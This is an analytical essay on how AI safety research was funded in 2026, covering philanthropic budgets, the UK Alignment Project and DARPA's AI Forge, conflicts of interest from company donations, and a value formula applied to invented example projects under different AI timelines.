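Philanthropies pay for much of the safety research done outside AI companies, and they expect to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. The best public guide to their giving is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small online funding platform, keeps up to date. Its estimates from November 1 are below.

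| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
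| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million |
| Sum of the estimates | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The sum for 2026 is probably too high. It counts some money twice, for example when Coefficient Giving pays BlueDot Impact, a training organization that makes small grants of its own. Several entries are targets or guesses. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but had not published a list of them by November. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling for everything it funds, including animal welfare. Some of the largest grants also cover two or three years, so researchers will not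 spend all of this money in 2026. It seems safe to say that philanthropies will commit more than $1 billion to AI safety this year, but the available figures don't support a much more exact estimate.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the total. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and training. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Manifund's figure for 2025 is higher because it includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general.

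Older totals are even less certain. *Announcing Trace* introduced a Manifund database that covered $2.8 billion of safety funding since 2003 as of August 2026, and $3.5 billion by November. Manifund's *Trace* includes rough estimates for funders that publish nothing, and AI does most of the sorting by cause. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, individual grants make up 9% of the recorded total. Totals can also include other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that about 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants went to AI.

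Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million main round in 2026. A safety researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down has fewer alternatives than Barto, who could apply to several agencies when reinforcement learning was out of fashion. This is a reason for governments to fund safety research even when philanthropic money is plentiful.

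Much more money may be coming from people who own shares in AI companies. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could support $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year across all causes. How much reaches AI safety depends on how soon donors can sell their shares, how quickly they give, and what else they care about.

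Money may not be the main shortage by then. Coefficient Giving says staff time already limits its grants more than anything else. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that the field has too few people who can judge proposals, especially small ones. That project's first round attracted 581 applications for $1 million and funded 33.

### Governments and companies

The British government has the clearest public budget for AI safety. Its science department planned to give the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) £66 million in the 2025–26 financial year and £60 million a year from then until 2030 (DSIT, 2025). The £60 million is about $80 million, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The budget also has to cover testing models and advising ministers, and inflation will reduce its value.

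Britain also has an agency for high-risk research, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs the £59 million program on AI with mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists specialists in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, and in formal verification, which means proving that software does what its designers intended.

In the United States, DARPA and the NSF have started a program called AI Forge. NSF describes 15 research challenges in interpretability, control and resistance to deliberate attacks. Universities would do the research, using computing power and models from frontier companies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the program by arguing that industry underfunds these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This argument is too broad, since companies already publish a lot of interpretability research and use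 control methods themselves. It's more convincing for specifically military problems, such as stopping an AI agent from leaking secrets between classified systems.

The program is still at an early stage. In August 2026 AI Forge listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. By November it was inviting proposals for one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

None of these figures includes what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers, which could be a large part of the true total. Companies also support outside researchers, often with computing power instead of money. In October, Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). The pledge is for computing capacity, not grant money,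 according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). A university cannot use it to pay a researcher, and providing it presumably costs Nvidia less than $250 million.

### The Alignment Project

The best-documented public scheme is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched on July 30, 2025 with just over £15 million. "Alignment" here means making AI systems act as people intend. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, applicants had to address either how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt or how to design systems that do not attempt them. UK government officials invited partners to contribute grants, cloud computing or investment in start-ups.

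UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* explains how the institute chose among more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, likely practical use and the strength of the team, and picked 101. Those applicants worked with the institute's researchers to improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. Sixty projects in eight countries won grants of £50,000 to £1 million, averaging about £450,000.

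About one applicant in thirteen succeeded, and the steepest cut came at the first stage. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) set the application deadline at September 10 and scheduled the shortlist for a week later. If staff kept to that timetable, they had seven days to judge more than 800 ideas, many from fields new to AI safety. That pace may well have put unusual proposals at a disadvantage.

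The winners were still a varied group, and few of the projects described here would improve a company's next product. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and both communicate in ordinary language that people can inspect. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a designer could achieve by making a system forget things. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might make a model's behavior easier to predict.

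National partners can support their own researchers through the scheme. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that four Canadian researchers won funding through CIFAR, the charity that had supported Hinton's program on neural networks.

By the time the government announced the winners in February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer, but it did not happen. Applications are closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

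Several people who ran the project, including Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, have left to start Resolution, a nonprofit that does mathematical and experimental research on alignment. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant took six weeks to agree. It is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project, which took almost seven months after launch to announce its winners.

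The two funders differed in speed partly because Coefficient Giving was dealing with one well-known team, while the institute was running an open competition. An open competition can find economists and physicists whom no philanthropist has heard of. But researchers who planned to apply in the summer of 2026 could not rely on the public scheme being open, and a government can hardly claim to be the more patient funder if its flagship program stops after one round.

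### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also contributed, but nobody has published how much they gave, so the companies' total share is unknown. The seven-member advisory board includes a Google DeepMind researcher. The fund is supposed to pay for research that companies neglect, but it may come to depend on those same companies.

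The danger seems small for the first round. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of already vetted projects that could be funded. The timing supports this, since the company joined after the application deadline. If OpenAI withdrew, the project would lose enough money for about 12 average grants out of 60, which would hurt it but not end it.

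Later rounds would be more exposed to a company's influence, because officials who hope it will give again have a reason to avoid topics it dislikes. They could do this without rejecting any proposals, by leaving a subject out of the call for applications. Research on misaligned AI is fairly comfortable for companies to support. OpenAI says it has no advantage over outsiders in many kinds of theoretical research, so it loses little by paying for them. It would have more reason to avoid funding a study that could lead regulators to block its next model.

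Advisers, as well as company donors, could be a source of bias. Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and his nonprofit won a grant. The board may have had no part in choosing the winners, but UK AISI did not explain in its announcement how it handled the overlap.

The funder Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies, but by default it gives the shares to a malaria charity so that it will not profit from the policies it supports. A public fund could accept company money if it disclosed each donor's contribution, received the money before officials chose topics, and did not let donors withdraw it because of the results. Company money for alignment theory is probably worth accepting on those terms. The conflict of interest is too direct for tests that determine whether a company may sell a model, or for research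 on harm to its customers.

### Matching the kind of funding to the problem

Open research grants suit work whose benefits no one can keep to themselves. The Foresight Institute, a small American funder, requires its grantees to release everything as open source. UK AISI's Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" (UK AISI, *Grants*). This is the right condition, but applicants have an obvious reason to say they meet it, so officials should also ask companies and other funders what they already plan to do.

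If the problem is that funders are impatient, the length of a grant matters more than its size. The Howard Hughes results support long grants that tolerate failure, but several safety schemes do the opposite. The Challenge Fund normally pays a month in arrears, and only after researchers report on agreed milestones. AI Forge aims to fund foundational research but offers one-year awards. A five-year fellowship that lets the researcher change topic, with one review near the end, would suit slow theoretical work better. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which a German investor started in September with €50 million, comes closer to this because it chooses people instead of projects, though it has not published how long its grants last.

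Computing credits help people who have ideas and time but no computing power. Thinking Machines, a company that releases models for download, offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on such models (Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026)). Credits don't help much when a researcher needs a closed model or a company's records. Resolution predicts that companies will withhold some of their best models from general release for long periods, and may share them only with outsiders who have very good security. This would favor large organizations. Governments, unlike philanthropies, can require companies to give qualified researchers access.

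Prizes work best when judges can easily tell whether someone has met the goal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which one frontier AI company's staff would help check another's security before the other releases a model. Judges can fairly easily tell whether such an inspection has taken place, but it is much harder to define in advance what would count as understanding why a neural network deceives people.

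A prize pays only after the work is done, so it does little for a researcher who needs income while doing it. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them, uses both grants and prizes. It gave $132,000 in grants to eight of more than 100 applicants, and $75,000 in prizes for finished work.

### A rule for setting priorities

A funder still has to choose between projects. One reasonable rule is to estimate:

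value of a grant = (D × p × q) − H

Here D is the project's importance, measured as the harm it would prevent if it worked. p is the chance of a useful result in time, and q is the chance that nobody else would fund the project. H is any harm the grant would cause by speeding up AI capabilities. A grant is worth making if its value exceeds its cost.

The three projects below and all the numbers are invented. Each project costs $10 million, and we assume for now that results are needed by 2050.

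| Invented project | D | p | q | H | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making chatbots follow instructions more reliably | $1 billion | 60% | 5% | $25 million | $5 million |
| Preventing accidents between rival companies' AI agents (3 years) | $500 million | 40% | 70% | $5 million | $135 million |
| AI that is safe by design (15 years) | $5 billion | 10% | 80% | $10 million | $390 million |

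The chatbot project is the most likely to succeed, and it would prevent twice as much harm as the study of accidents. But companies would almost certainly do it anyway, so a $10 million grant would add only $5 million of value. A funder who looked only at importance and the chance of success would rank the project first.

The chance that nobody else would fund a project, q, can change quickly, so funders need to check what other funders support as well as what companies neglect. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others invited proposals for up to $10 million of research on the safety of interacting AI systems. If that call lowered q for the accident study from 70% to 20%, the study's value would fall from $135 million to $35 million. Similarly, Resolution's $160 million should make other funders less confident that good work on alignment theory will go unfunded.

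New money can also move researchers between organizations without adding to their number. Resolution pays well above the usual rates for nonprofits and universities, and admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced people by hiring those other new organizations need. If a grant lets one good team hire away half of another, the funder should subtract the second team's loss from the first team's gain. Paying people to enter the field avoids this problem, at least once they are trained.

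The rule can't produce precise rankings. If D, p and q could each be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of eight, which is more than enough to reverse the order of the last two projects. But the rule can still help two officials who disagree about the safe-by-design project find out whether they disagree about its importance, its chance of success or what others will fund.

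### Whether a fifteen-year program would finish too late

The best objection to long-term funding of AI safety research is that the results may come after the systems they were meant to make safe. A program that starts in 2027 and takes 15 years would finish in 2042. If companies build AI systems in 2030 that are far more capable than people, a proof in 2042 of how to build them safely will not be much use.

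Forecasts from 2026 differ on when highly capable AI will arrive. Coefficient Giving says many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within the next few years. Resolution's founders think superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could arrive that soon too, and are planning around the next two or three years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May. The panelists estimated when AI would outperform all but the best tenth of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, said 2047.

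These forecasts are about different events, so they conflict less than they appear to. AI could become dangerous before it could do every office job. People who start AI safety organizations are also more likely than most to think the danger is close. On the other hand, the panel answered before the autumn's AI proofs in mathematics. A funder should not be confident in any of these dates.

The table shows how the value of the hypothetical 15-year project changes with the date. The chances for the earlier dates are small but not zero because the project could produce a partial result before the program ends.

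| Results needed by | Chance of a useful result in time (p) | Value of the 15-year project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.2% | −$2 million |
| 2035 | 1% | $30 million |
| 2050 | 10% | $390 million |

The accident study would finish by 2030, so it is worth $135 million in every case. A funder who is certain that results are needed by 2030 should drop the long project, and one who is certain that they are needed by 2050 should prefer it. Most funders should be unsure. If a funder thinks there is a 90% chance that the date is 2030 and a 10% chance that it is 2050, the long project is worth about $37 million on average, nearly four times its cost, even though it will probably finish too late. The chance of the later date would have to be above about 35% for the long project to be worth more than the accident study.

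Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is a reason to divide the money between projects with different deadlines. Coefficient Giving has one team that plans for transformative AI within a few years, while its other teams hedge across a range of dates. Long projects also protect against a change in technology. OpenAI argues that funders should support some research that would matter even if today's main methods stop improving. In that case, advanced AI would probably take longer to arrive and might work quite differently, making much of the research on current models out of date.

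Funders can also pay for a long program in stages. Of Resolution's $160 million, $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. A funder could conduct a serious review of a 15-year program every five years and stop funding it if the deadline had come closer. But frequent reviews would bring back the pressure for quick results that long grants are meant to remove.

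### What a long program produces early

A long program also trains people, who can be useful well before it ends. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a summer program that some students had started as a side project. The program became MATS, which trains alignment researchers, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* counts it among the funder's most important grantees. In August 2023 four donors on Manifund's platform gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a group that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study neural networks. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Timaeus later merged into Resolution. The $160 million grant came about three years after the $143,000 in initial funding.

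Funders tell these stories about their successes, and most small grants do not lead to anything similar. But even a modest effect would matter. If the researchers trained in the first three years of the 15-year project did $20 million worth of good elsewhere by 2030, the project would be worth $18 million even with the earliest deadline, which is more than it cost.

How easily people can switch to an urgent safety problem if the deadline changes depends on what their program taught them. Someone who has spent four years learning to prove theorems about learning algorithms can probably switch. A narrow project that trains people to use one company's current tools gives them fewer options.

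### AI systems that do the research

AI may also make long research programs much shorter, and Resolution's plans rely on this. Its founders wrote that AI agents had become good enough at programming to run experiments, and that AI had begun to contribute to mathematics, citing an AI disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. They wrote this before AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the case for automating mathematical work is now stronger.

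Suppose the 15-year project would spend 12 years producing results and 3 years checking them. If AI made producing results ten times faster but did not speed up checking, the project would take 4.2 years, with more than two-thirds of that time spent on checking. It would finish in 2031, early enough for a 2035 deadline, and its value under that deadline would rise from $30 million to $390 million.

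But the same AI systems would also speed up capabilities research, so the deadline might come sooner too. If results that seemed necessary by 2050 turned out to be necessary by 2030, a program that finished in 2031 would still be late. Automation helps only if it speeds up safety research at least as much as capabilities research. That may not happen, because it is easier to measure whether a model has become more capable than whether it has become safe.

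Mathematics is the most favorable case because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a mathematician does not need to trust the AI that wrote it. But a theorem about safety depends on definitions and assumptions, and we may learn little about a real neural network from a valid proof about an idealized training process. Resolution's founders think that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems are still much worse than the best researchers at judging which questions are worth pursuing. They want to test each theory with experiments as well as proofs, and to have models from different companies check each other's work. They are not confident that this will be enough, even if the AI systems are honestly trying to help.

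One of the research challenges DARPA set for AI Forge is to find ways to judge AI-produced science when the work goes beyond what human experts know and nobody has a correct answer to compare it with. DARPA's proposals include AI judges and tests of whether those judges are reliable. This research is a good candidate for public money because every laboratory could use a better way to check results, and no company could easily charge them all for it.

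Automation also changes which people are scarce. A group with thousands of AI agents may need fewer assistants to run experiments, but it will need more people who can tell an important result from a plausible mistake. Resolution says researchers now learn to do this through long experience and close supervision, but it doesn't plan to hire people who need much mentoring, so someone else will have to train them. A student who starts a five-year fellowship in 2027 would finish in 2032, which is late on the shortest forecasts but early on most others.
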